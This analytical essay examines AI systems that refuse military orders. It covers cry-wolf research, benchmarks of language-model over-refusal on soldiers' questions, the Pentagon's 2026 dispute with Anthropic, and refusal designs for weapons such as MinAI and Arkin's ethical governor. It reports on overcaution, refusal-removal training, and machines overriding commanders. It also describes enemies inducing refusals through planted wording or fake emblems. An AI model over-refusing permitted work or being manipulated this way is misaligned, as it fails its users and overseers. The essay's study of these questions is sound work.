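On Guam the institution silenced the alarm, but psychologists have more often studied what happens when an alarm keeps sounding. The cry-wolf effect is a slower or weaker response to true alarms after many false ones. Shlomo Breznitz, an Israeli psychologist, gave the classic account in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. Heart rate and other bodily measures showed less fear the second time. This showed that a single false alarm can make the next one less credible, though people who are less frightened may still act.

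In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, only some of which were true. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate that the alarms were true, so if half were true, they answered about half. The other 10% or so answered either all of them or none.

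Matching would be disastrous in the strike example, where about 15% of refusals were right. If officers accepted 15% of the refusals with no way of telling which were correct, they would accept only 1 or 2 of the AI's 9 correct ones. Including the unlawful order that the AI missed, 8 or 9 of the 10 unlawful strikes would go ahead. The refusals would prevent perhaps 14% of the unlawful strikes, even though the AI refused 90% of them.

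False alarms also seem to do more damage than misses. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley had 32 students track a target while an automated aid monitored gauges for them. They measured compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) separately from reliance (taking no action when it is silent). Misses reduced only reliance, while false alarms reduced both and hurt overall performance more.

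For a refusing AI, the loss of compliance is plainly bad, because officers would override correct refusals. The loss of reliance is less clearly bad. Officers who don't assume an order is lawful just because the AI accepts it may keep checking orders themselves, and would then catch some of the unlawful ones it lets through. That benefit is real, but false refusals are a harmful way to get it, and it depends on officers having time to check.

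The best-known field study, however, did not find a strong cry-wolf effect. Wickens and colleagues, in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), examined 495 alerts that had warned American controllers of aircraft coming too close together. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with rates at individual control centres ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with a higher share of false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no sign that they missed more true alerts or responded more slowly. Often they had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

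The most likely explanation is that the controllers could check each alarm against the traffic on their screens, which they had years of practice in reading. Bliss's students had little to go on except how often the alarm had been right before. A fairly high rate of false refusals might therefore do little harm at a headquarters, where an officer with live video and a lawyer in the room is in a similar position to the controllers. An officer who gets only the word "refused" from a missile thirty kilometres away has little more to go on than the students did.

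Research on tornado warnings is also divided. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Soldiers are unlikely to stay so misinformed about false refusals, because each one does them some harm and they will talk about it.

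These results support a narrower claim than the fable does. False alarms reliably weaken people's responses when they have no other way to judge an alarm, but the effect can be small or absent when they do.

### Do officers trust military AI?

Evidence on military officers is thinner, and it concerns AI that helps rather than AI that refuses. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar, ran survey experiments with officers at American war colleges, from which the services draw many of their future generals and admirals. He reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023 that officers were more comfortable with AI under human oversight than with AI acting alone, and that they could support adopting a system they did not much trust. That is a problem for a refusal capability, because an army could buy and field the system and its officers could still override it whenever it got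 in the way.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested behaviour rather than opinions by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too heavily, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so soldiers may behave differently. If the pattern holds for them, a short course on AI might leave officers too ready to accept the system's advice, including when it wrongly identifies a lawful target as forbidden.

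Neither project had people work with a machine that declined their orders. People can trust an AI's advice and still resent its veto, as the early reaction to Auto GCAS suggests.

### From terrain to targets

The most useful thing to borrow from Auto GCAS is how it sets its threshold. An army could show experienced officers and military lawyers a series of strikes with steadily stronger signs that the target was protected, and record where each would stop. It could then set the AI to refuse only beyond the point where nearly all had stopped. The AI would rarely annoy a competent commander, and would intervene mainly when people were exhausted, rushed or missing information, the nearest equivalent to a pilot blacking out. This threshold is close to the "manifestly unlawful" standard for soldiers. It would also let through many strikes that are unlawful but arguable, which may be most unlawful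 strikes.

Waiting for better evidence carries over only partly to missiles. A missile's camera captures more detail as it gets closer, so a later decision should be more accurate. But a late refusal leaves the operator no time to overrule it, and the camera can't show some relevant facts, such as the target's military value, at any distance.

Mountains are also in the same place in war as in peacetime, so 1,670 successful recoveries in testing are strong evidence about the next one. The same number of successful trials with a missile that can refuse to strike would be much weaker evidence, because the enemy can study the missile after the trials end and disguise its launchers to make it refuse. An enemy would gain little by making an F-16 pull up over a mountain that isn't there, and would have to tamper with a map stored on board to do it.

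Pilots can also judge an intervention more easily than commanders can judge a refusal. A pilot who wakes up to find the jet climbing away from the desert floor knows at once that the system was right. When a missile breaks off its attack on a van, often nobody ever finds out who was inside. If the van carried fighters, they may attack the next day and the unit will remember the refusal, but if it carried a family, nothing further happens. Commanders will therefore tend to hear more about false refusals than correct ones, and could come to distrust a system that is right more often than they think.

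Auto GCAS and a combat AI that refuses orders also benefit different people. Auto GCAS won pilots over because it saved pilots, some of whom came back to thank the engineers. A correct refusal saves strangers on the other side of the front, while a false one harms the attacking troops. Those troops may care a good deal about the strangers and about staying out of prison, but they have less reason than an F-16 pilot to tolerate the system's mistakes.

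## Language models that refuse soldiers' questions, and the Pentagon's response

Soldiers already use one kind of AI that refuses requests, the language model. A public model may refuse to answer a sergeant who asks how insurgents wire a roadside bomb. Companies train these models to decline requests that look dangerous because most users are civilians, and a few of them want to hurt people. Much ordinary military work involves requests that look dangerous in the same way. Researchers have begun to measure how often models refuse such questions, and their results range from almost never to almost always.

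### Questions chosen to provoke a refusal

EdgeRunner AI, a company that sells language models for military use, reported the highest refusal rates. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, its researchers FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put 221 questions to 31 public models and 3 military ones. US Army veterans wrote the questions without help from AI, and the main author had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. They aimed for questions that soldiers often ask but that a model would probably refuse.

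To score the replies, a program first searched each one for stock phrases such as "I can't" or "I'm unable". If it found one, another language model classified the reply as a flat refusal on grounds of safety or policy, a deflection (a vague answer or a change of subject), or an admission that the model lacked the information. Blank replies had a separate category. The researchers had tried using the judging model alone, but it often marked full answers as refusals because the violent content triggered its own safety training. With the phrase search in place, three judging models agreed about 99% of the time. They could still all make the same mistake, and a vague reply with none of the stock phrases presumably passed as an answer.

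Among the public models, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 answered the most questions (66.7%) and OpenAI's small GPT 5 Nano the fewest (1.5%). Amazon's Nova 2 Lite flatly refused the most (98.2%). Larger models did not reliably do better. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 refused 95.2%, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1% and deflected another 12.8%. The version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast that replies at once answered 58.1% of the questions, but the version that reasons first answered 16.6%.

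EdgeRunner trained an open OpenAI model further on military material, but it still refused 96.7% of the questions, almost the same as the original's 97.0%. The company then removed most of the refusals from this model. Its answer rate rose from 3.0% to 69.5%, and its scores on other military tests fell by only 2% on average. For a version that answered 93% of the questions, those scores fell by about 14%. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that the lasting solution is to build military models from the ground up, without the training that produces refusals.

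EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though it also published an embarrassing result for its own model, which makes the numbers easier to believe. The company keeps the veterans' questions private and offers audits only to US military personnel and civil servants, so outsiders cannot check whether every question was legitimate.

### Why other tests find far fewer refusals

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found hardly any refusals. Its test has 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement (a force's own rules on when its troops may fire) and the US military's ethics regulation. One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and asks what limits it. The correct option states the proportionality rule. Of the 21 models tested, 15 refused no questions and the other six refused between 0.4% and 1.7% of them, for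 a total of 33 refusals in nearly 11,000 replies. The true number may be lower, because the researchers counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal.

Some refusals clustered on questions about when a unit may fire, apparently because words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" triggered the models' safety training. A model from the Qwen family also declined questions about the law of neutrality, perhaps because they touched on borders and sovereignty. With only 33 cases, these patterns are suggestive at best. Wrong answers would cause more trouble than refusals for a headquarters that used these models. They made up about 5% of the best models' replies and nearly 19% of the worst model's.

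The third study, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), used 2,390 real requests from an American contest in which student teams defend live computer networks against professional attackers. The models, now old (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3), refused 12.2% of the requests, counting watered-down help as refusal. They refused most often where the students most needed help, refusing 43.8% of requests to make a system harder to break into and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software. They refused no questions about reading activity logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

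Students who explained that they had permission were refused more often than those who didn't. The models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorization, for instance by stating that the writer was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. Most of the gap seems to come from the justification itself, not from people justifying only the requests that sound bad. When the researchers reworded the requests to leave out the justification, the rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick them. The researchers also report a refusal rate of 50% for requests that combined a claim of authorization with an alarming word, but that figure deserves little weight because their other percentages imply that only about ten requests had both.

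Models have some basis for not relying on a user's claim to be a soldier. Anyone can type that they are a colonel, whereas a nuclear lock's code works because a stranger is very unlikely to guess it. An army would do better to check users' identities at login and supply a model trained to assume that its users are soldiers.

| Study | Requests | Form of reply | Refusal rate, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
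| FitzGerald and colleagues | 221, chosen to provoke refusals | Written answer | 25.8% to 98.2% (public models) |
| Johns and colleagues | 519, checked to keep violence out | A, B or C | 0% to 1.7% |
| Campbell and colleagues | 2,390, from a live contest | Written answer | 6.6% to 19.5% |

Differences between the models explain little of the gap in refusal rates, since GPT-5 Mini refused none of the questions in ARMOR 2025 but 94.7% of the veterans' questions. The biggest difference is how the researchers picked the questions. The veterans looked for requests that models refuse, whereas Johns and colleagues checked the ARMOR 2025 questions by hand to remove violent content, so that safety filters would not react to keywords alone. The form of the reply probably matters too, because a written answer about explosives might give someone a new way to hurt people, while picking the option that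 correctly states a rule does not.

None of the three rates is the one a staff officer would meet in an ordinary week. If p is the share of the officer's questions that resemble the veterans', the overall rate is

F = p × F_hard + (1 − p) × F_easy

In ARMOR 2025, models refuse on average roughly 95% of the hard questions and 0.3% of the easy ones. A model with those rates would refuse about 2% of a user's questions if one in fifty were hard, and about 19% if one in five were. A supply officer might therefore find the model usable while a bomb-disposal team finds it useless.

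The EdgeRunner results also describe public models, most of which the researchers reached through the same connections any paying customer uses. A model that gets a question about explosives this way can't tell a soldier from a terrorist, and refusing may be right for the public but wrong for the soldier. The versions that companies supply to armed forces can behave differently, and so can newer models. The latest models EdgeRunner tested were GPT 5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Flash. Companies have since released later generations, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which Gupta and Tanwisuth tested on civilian requests.

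### No unlawful orders in the tests

All three studies measure false refusals, but none tests whether a model refuses unlawful orders, so they can't show how well its refusals separate lawful requests from unlawful ones. EdgeRunner had AI write two more sets of questions and deliberately filtered requests for illegal activities out of one. That makes sense for counting false refusals, but an army also needs to know whether a model will refuse unlawful orders.

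DeepSeek R1, for example, refused about 26% of the veterans' legitimate questions. If it also refused 26% of unlawful requests, its d′ would be zero, and its refusals would be worthless as a safeguard. If it refused 95% of unlawful requests, its d′ would be about 2.3. The published results fit either rate. A high rate of false refusals makes a high d′ harder to reach. GPT 5.2 refused 95% of the veterans' questions, so even if it refused 99% of unlawful requests, its d′ would be only about 0.7 on material of this kind.

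The same gap makes it hard to judge EdgeRunner's altered model. It refuses far fewer legitimate questions than before, but FitzGerald and colleagues did not test whether it would still refuse to help plan an attack on a clinic. If the alteration mainly raised the threshold for refusing, the model probably also lost much of its ability to refuse unlawful requests. The researchers recommend that military models keep the safety behaviours that don't stop soldiers from carrying out a mission, but that recommendation doesn't cover what a model should do when the mission itself is unlawful.

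A good score on ARMOR 2025 doesn't show that a model will follow the law of war either. A model may pick out the correct statement of the proportionality rule and still plan a disproportionate strike when an officer asks for one. Johns and colleagues also note that their questions don't cover deception by an enemy.

If certain wording makes a language model refuse requests, an enemy could put that wording in documents it expects the other side to capture, or in malicious software it sends into a network. When an analyst gives the model this material, the model might refuse a lawful request because of text the enemy wrote. The analyst would see the refusal and could try again. Campbell and colleagues worry more about AI agents, which carry out a series of steps without a person watching each one. If an agent's underlying model refuses to examine an intruder's program, the agent could leave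 the network exposed and still report that it had finished the job.

### A contract, a company and a model

In 2025 a commercial version of Claude wrongly refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, saw no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even carelessly. The Pentagon was using different models, Anthropic's Claude Gov, which are made for national security work. Government lawyers still brought up the episode repeatedly in 2026, after the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out.

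The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's terms of use to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of its sensitive systems. He accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

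Officials' warnings about such a veto often failed to distinguish between the contract, the company's power over its product, and the model's behaviour. Suppose an officer asks Claude to pick targets for drones that will attack without human approval. Anthropic's contract forbids this use, but Lin found that the company has no technical means of enforcing its policy on the military and cannot see the military's prompts. If Anthropic learned of the breach later, it could protest or stop supplying models. In theory, it could also tamper with the model so that it fails at such tasks or shuts down. The model might also decline because of the way Anthropic trained it. In that case, nobody at Anthropic would make a decision at that moment, and changing the contract would not change the reply.

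Only this last case is the kind of refusal that matters for combat AI. The commercial Claude has filters that can step in when they detect harmful activity. The monitor on Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot see, and cannot block anything, so a refusal by Claude Gov would have to come from the model's training.

Some of the officials' fears were about Anthropic's behaviour as a contractor. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memo that the company wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that its leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a ban. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that defence officials feared the company might raise questions at critical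 junctures, which Anthropic denied. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Lin noted that Michael identified no step by the company to stop that use, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon the company had no objection. Having to call a supplier for permission during an operation would be a real problem, but it would arise only for the two uses Anthropic had banned.

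The Pentagon also feared tampering. It argued in a court filing, quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" or change the model's behaviour before or during combat. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" and make it useless to the military. Anthropic replied, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), that it has no "kill switch" and cannot see a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government did not rebut this in Lin's court. A deployed Claude model does not change until someone replaces it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it. A flaw planted before delivery could still get past those tests, a risk that applies to any supplier's model.

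Michael also feared that operators could be using Claude on a mission when "the model itself learns what you're trying to do… and it stops working", as Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) quoted him. In a television interview, he objected to a company's policy preferences being "baked into the model". Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* called this nonsensical as a reason to single out Anthropic.

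Michael's scenario is partly wrong, because a deployed Claude model doesn't learn from one mission to the next. Within a single conversation, though, a language model does take earlier messages into account, so it could answer nine questions and refuse the tenth once the purpose became clear. Anthropic's point that there is no kill switch doesn't address this, since a model can refuse even if nobody can alter it.

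Testing addresses the problem better, but only in part. If a model answers 3,000 test questions without a single refusal, testers can be 95% confident that it refuses fewer than about one in 1,000 questions of that kind. The result doesn't cover questions unlike those in the test, and a war will produce many of those. Yashweer Singh, a policy researcher writing in The Wire, points out that a model that refuses a direct request may behave differently inside a larger system, where other programs prepare its inputs and filter its outputs. The Pentagon would therefore have to test the whole system that officers use.

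Both sides based their positions on the unpredictability of AI. Michael thought it too risky to depend on a model that might stop. Defense One, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic's executives argued they needed limits because they could not guarantee safe behaviour in lethal autonomous operations. Michael was concerned with the "always" half of the always/never dilemma, and Anthropic with the "never" half. In February 2026 Claude was the only leading model available on the Pentagon's classified networks, so an officer whose lawful request it refused could not have asked a rival of similar quality there. Defense One's sources expected that regaining a comparable model would take three months or more.

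### Two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes (Anthropic 2026, appeal brief), so the dispute went to two courts. On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for criticizing official policy, had denied it a fair process, and had no sound basis for the designation before her. By then the government's lawyers had backed away from arguing that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models. They also conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. This concession weakens any case against Anthropic based on Claude's refusals, since any supplier's model might refuse something.

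The federal appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. It held that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it probably would, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, the September ruling stands and the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems.

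### When OpenAI's model declines a task

Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that afternoon that if a model declined a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make the model do it. Altman later said much the same, according to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*, and added that operational decisions belonged to the government. By Altman's account, then, the Pentagon had agreed to accept refusals from OpenAI's models by the day it punished another company for supposedly seeking a veto.

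OpenAI also kept a good deal of control over its models. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company will run them from the cloud, with full discretion over its "safety stack", the layers of safeguards around a model. OpenAI will not supply models without safety training, and it can update the classifiers, programs that check how people use the models. It can therefore change its safeguards while the military is using the system. Officials had accused Anthropic of having this kind of power over Claude, but Lin found that Anthropic did not have it.

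The contract nevertheless allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, who asked which provision prevails if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. The answer depends on contract language that neither side had made public, so an officer who received a false refusal would not know whether OpenAI had to fix it.

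The Pentagon had wanted such refusals to be rare. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a contract document that the publication obtained through a public records lawsuit. The document defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", but it doesn't specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

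OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the phrase is in force. OpenAI says the department proposed it in a draft, the company rejected it, and the final contract leaves it out. The Pentagon's spokesman said no active contract with OpenAI contains it. Some evidence suggests otherwise. None of the released documents was marked as a draft, and a separate paper dated 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the version with this number. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later said it was not the final version. The agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the Pentagon blacked out all of its text. The documents show that the Pentagon asked for the clause. It is uncertain whether OpenAI ever accepted it, and publishing the final section would settle the question.

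Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. A more generous reading is that the Pentagon wanted to avoid false refusals like those EdgeRunner counted, which could also teach officers to ignore correct refusals. The phrase fits both readings because it counts every refusal as a defect, so a model that helped with any order, including a massacre, would fully meet it.

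A better clause would limit each error separately and require tests with both lawful and unlawful requests. For example, it might let the model refuse at most 1% of lawful requests and require it to refuse at least 95% of unlawful ones. On the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, meeting both limits requires a d′ of about 4. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured about 2.4 on civilian requests. If military requests are no easier to tell apart, a model with a d′ of 2.4 that refused only 1% of lawful requests would refuse just over half of the unlawful ones.

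## A weapon designed to abort when it sees a protected sign

A missile could refuse some strikes by recognising a few things that the law protects, such as a red cross on a roof, and breaking off its attack if one appeared unexpectedly. It would not need to understand its orders or the law. Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz (2018), who both worked in Australian defence research, proposed adding this ability to the kinds of guided weapon that armed forces already own in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*. They were replying to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and feared that the ban it wanted on autonomous weapons would also prevent armies from using AI to stop mistaken attacks.

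This idea is called minimally-just AI, or MinAI. It is minimal because the software deals only with what a weapon must not hit. The software does not choose targets or judge whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate.

### From the order to the abort

People choose the target through the usual military process and give the weapon its location. As the weapon approaches, its software searches the area for protected symbols and places, signals of surrender, and people out of the fight, such as the wounded. If it finds something protected that the planners did not expect, it aborts the ordered attack and carries out a failsafe action the designers chose beforehand, such as steering into open ground. It also keeps a log so investigators can review the decision.

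The weapon aborts when it detects something protected in the target area that the planners did not expect there. It therefore needs a record of what they expected, and whoever writes that record largely determines what the weapon will refuse.

Galliott and Scholz hope to prevent accidents such as a missile strike on a Red Cross building, or a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses. The building may well have a large emblem on its roof, but the train carries none, so the software would have to recognise trains and treat them as protected. An apartment block full of families has no emblem either. If only 3 of the 10 unlawful orders in the earlier example involved something the weapon could recognise, even a perfect detector would stop no more than 3.

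MinAI cannot judge proportionality, so it can also refuse a lawful strike when nobody is trying to deceive it, for instance if an ambulance stops briefly beside a command bunker. In this case the refusal may do little harm, since the bunker will still be there when the ambulance leaves, and many commanders would have waited anyway.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Galliott and Scholz offered MinAI as a simpler alternative to the ethical governor, which they considered the most advanced attempt to build a machine that reasons about everything the law permits. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and colleagues built a prototype of the governor in the late 2000s with US Army funding. The governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits, sits between the software that decides to fire and the weapon.

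It first turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a medical facility. It then compares these with two sets of rules. Prohibitions come mainly from the law of war. Obligations come from the rules of engagement for the mission, for instance that the robot must attack enemy convoys. If T means that the robot has firmly identified the target, each F is a prohibition that the attack would break, and each O is an obligation that applies, the robot may fire only if

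T and not (F₁ or F₂ or …) and (O₁ or O₂ or …)

A single prohibition is enough to stop an attack. Without an obligation, the robot holds fire even if the law would let it shoot.

Another component then estimates the damage. It starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the release point that would destroy the target with the least harm. If that harm is still too great, it tries a weaker weapon. The amount of harm allowed depends on the target's importance, rated from 1 to 5. In the prototype, a target rated 1 justified no collateral damage, and a target rated 5 justified even a high level. Arkin's team made these values up for the demonstration. An army would have to choose real ones, but Dinstein pointed out that civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit.

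In one simulation, a drone found an enemy convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building, and chose one that might kill the people in the taxi. In the same scene, the cruder MinAI would have aborted if the planners had not known about the hospital. Otherwise, it would have attacked without considering the apartment building or the taxi.

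In another simulation, the drone found fighters gathered in a cemetery and held its fire. The scenario recreated a 2006 incident in which US forces declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. Arkin's team counted this as a success, but the rule that stopped the drone forbids attacks on any target near a cultural landmark. Fighters in a cemetery can still be lawful targets, so the rule would also block some lawful strikes. An enemy who learned of the rule could gather in cemeteries to keep the drone from firing.

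Galliott and Scholz argue that a system this complex can make fatal mistakes in more ways. MinAI can only cancel an attack that people have ordered, whereas an error in the governor could let a robot make an attack that nobody had specifically approved. In 2018 they also doubted that AI would soon be able to reason about the whole law, or that such AI could run on a computer small and cheap enough for a disposable weapon. AI has improved enormously since then, so their doubt about the computer is now the stronger of the two.

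### Overruling the governor

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe how people could overrule a refusal. The system shows the operator each prohibition that the attack would break, with an explanation and, on request, the text of the law. The operator has to tick off each prohibition. Two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, then authorise the attack with separate codes. The system reports the override to military lawyers and to international authorities. By contrast, the operator can stop an attack alone and at once.

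The design treats an override as a switch that reverses whatever the governor decides, which is dangerous if implemented literally. Suppose an operator uses the switch to stop an attack that the governor has approved. If the governor then detects a clinic and withdraws its approval while the switch is still on, the switch turns that refusal into permission to fire. A real weapon would need separate controls for stopping an attack and forcing one.

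Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out the override that can force an attack, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". That would protect civilians from a commander who wants to break the law, but it would also prevent anyone from reversing a refusal that an enemy had caused by deception. With the override, a headquarters could correct a false refusal by a drone that can circle for an hour, but would not have time to correct one by a missile in its last kilometre.

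### If the enemy paints a red cross

Galliott and Scholz expected critics to say that enemies would put red crosses on military targets. They reply first that this is unlawful and call it perfidy, although strictly perfidy requires using the trick to kill, injure or capture someone. They accept that many fighters ignore the law, so its main use here is to punish the deceiver afterwards. MinAI would also make the deception more rewarding, because a missile would have to act on a red cross within seconds, whereas analysts may take days to decide whether to believe it.

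They also suggest checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross. This should work well for a fixed building when planners have days to prepare, but less well for ambulances and field hospitals, which move. A missing record also does not prove that a sign is false. If a missile aborts, planners can use its log to run the same check before a second strike, so a false cross on a warehouse may gain the enemy only a few hours. Galliott and Scholz add that forces could use surveillance to watch for further attempts, but this too helps only after the first one.

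A missile in flight has no time for such checks. Suppose, for illustration, that its camera has 640 pixels across a 10-degree view, and the software needs an emblem to be 20 pixels wide. A 5-metre cross on a roof reaches that size at about 920 metres, which is 3.7 seconds from impact at 250 metres per second. The missile could still land 100 metres away by turning at about 1.5 g. A 1-metre cross on an ambulance becomes readable only 0.7 seconds before impact. Landing 100 metres away would then take a turn of nearly 40 g, so the missile could probably only destroy itself. A better camera or a slower drone would allow more time, but hardly enough to consult the Red Cross before impact.

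Their most important answer is that MinAI reacts only to protected things the planners did not expect. If analysts have already found that the cross on a warehouse is false, they can record this and the weapon will ignore the cross.

| | Planners know about the sign | Planners do not know about the sign |
|---|---|---|
| The sign is real | No abort | Abort, usually correct |
| The sign is false | No abort | Abort, possibly a false refusal |

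A deceiver therefore has to keep the sign hidden until the planners have finished. Soldiers could spread a sheet with a red cross over a rocket launcher when they hear an air-raid warning. The weapon would then abort because the planners did not expect the sign, as it would for a real ambulance that had just arrived. The rule depends only on what the planners knew, so it cannot distinguish a genuine sign from a false one.

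As with the disguised targets in the earlier example, late fakes lower the share of refusals that are right. If something protected really appears unexpectedly in 5 of every 1,000 strikes, the enemy adds 45 fakes, and the weapon recognises both equally well, only 10% of its aborts will be for something real. The correct aborts may still save many lives, and some of the 45 disguised targets will still be there the next day, though the rocket launcher probably won't be.

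If a commander knows that a building is a working clinic and orders an attack anyway, the clinic counts as "expected" and the weapon carries on. Under this rule, MinAI prevents mistakes but not deliberate crimes. Galliott and Scholz mention programming the locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites into weapons. A list that planners could not edit would stop the deliberate attack on the clinic, but also lawful attacks on a hospital or school that had lost its protection.

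They also want to make MinAI's code and the images used to train it available to everyone. Researchers could then test it under realistic conditions, including against markings that confuse image recognition, as in well-known experiments with altered stop signs. Poorer countries could adopt it cheaply, and arms companies would be under pressure to use it. Sharing should help the software recognise faded or dirty emblems, and so reduce the number of times a weapon fails to abort when it should. It would do little about a well-painted false cross, because the software would be correct to detect a red cross there. An enemy could also download the software and use it to test false emblems made from sheets and paint before deploying them.

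An enemy could also shoot at the weapon or blind its camera. Galliott and Scholz answer that a humanitarian site would not fire in self-defence, so the weapon no longer needs MinAI. This is reasonable for a launcher that fires at the weapon, but not for the clinic next door. If the weapon continues its attack when its camera is blinded, blinding it is not enough to save the target, but nearby civilians lose the protection MinAI was supposed to give them.

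Their conclusion that countermeasures leave the moral case for MinAI undiminished is too strong. Against an enemy who fakes protected signs late, the case depends on how many lost strikes are acceptable to save one ambulance and whether the army can attack again. The case is still good if the enemy doesn't do this or the target is fixed.

### Should a robot refuse?

Grimal and Pollard want machines to judge much more than signs. They argue that soldiers have many reasons to carry out a bad order. Disobeying can bring a court martial, end a career or look like cowardice, and soldiers can never be sure anyone will support them. A machine has no career to protect and could compare an order with the law far faster than a person.

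The proposed test first authenticates the order, then checks distinction, proportionality and precautions in a continuous loop. After that, it checks the rules of engagement and other legal duties. If the order fails, the machine can refuse in three ways. In a passive refusal, it reports the problem to the person who gave the order but allows similar orders. In an active refusal, it rejects the order at once but still allows similar ones. A preventative refusal also blocks similar orders.

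In one scenario, a fighter pilot in a dogfight decides to fire. The machine may detect a risk that bad weather has hidden from the pilot, such as debris falling on troops or civilians below, and it would then refuse passively or actively. Grimal and Pollard accept that this might slightly increase the danger to the pilot. They suggest that the same test might have saved Iran Air flight 655, the civilian airliner that the American warship USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, by detecting its identification signal.

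Fear of punishment discourages soldiers from refusing lawful orders, though Grimal and Pollard are right that it can also make people obey when they shouldn't. A machine has no such restraint apart from the threshold its designers choose. If warships held fire whenever they received a civilian signal, an attacking aircraft would have a strong reason to send one. Grimal and Pollard compare their system to an aircraft's anti-stall mechanism, which corrects pilots' mistakes, but they note that a malfunctioning one led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019. They assume future AI so capable that they would call it, at first sight, "conscious", so their argument gives little reason to let a less capable machine make the final decision.

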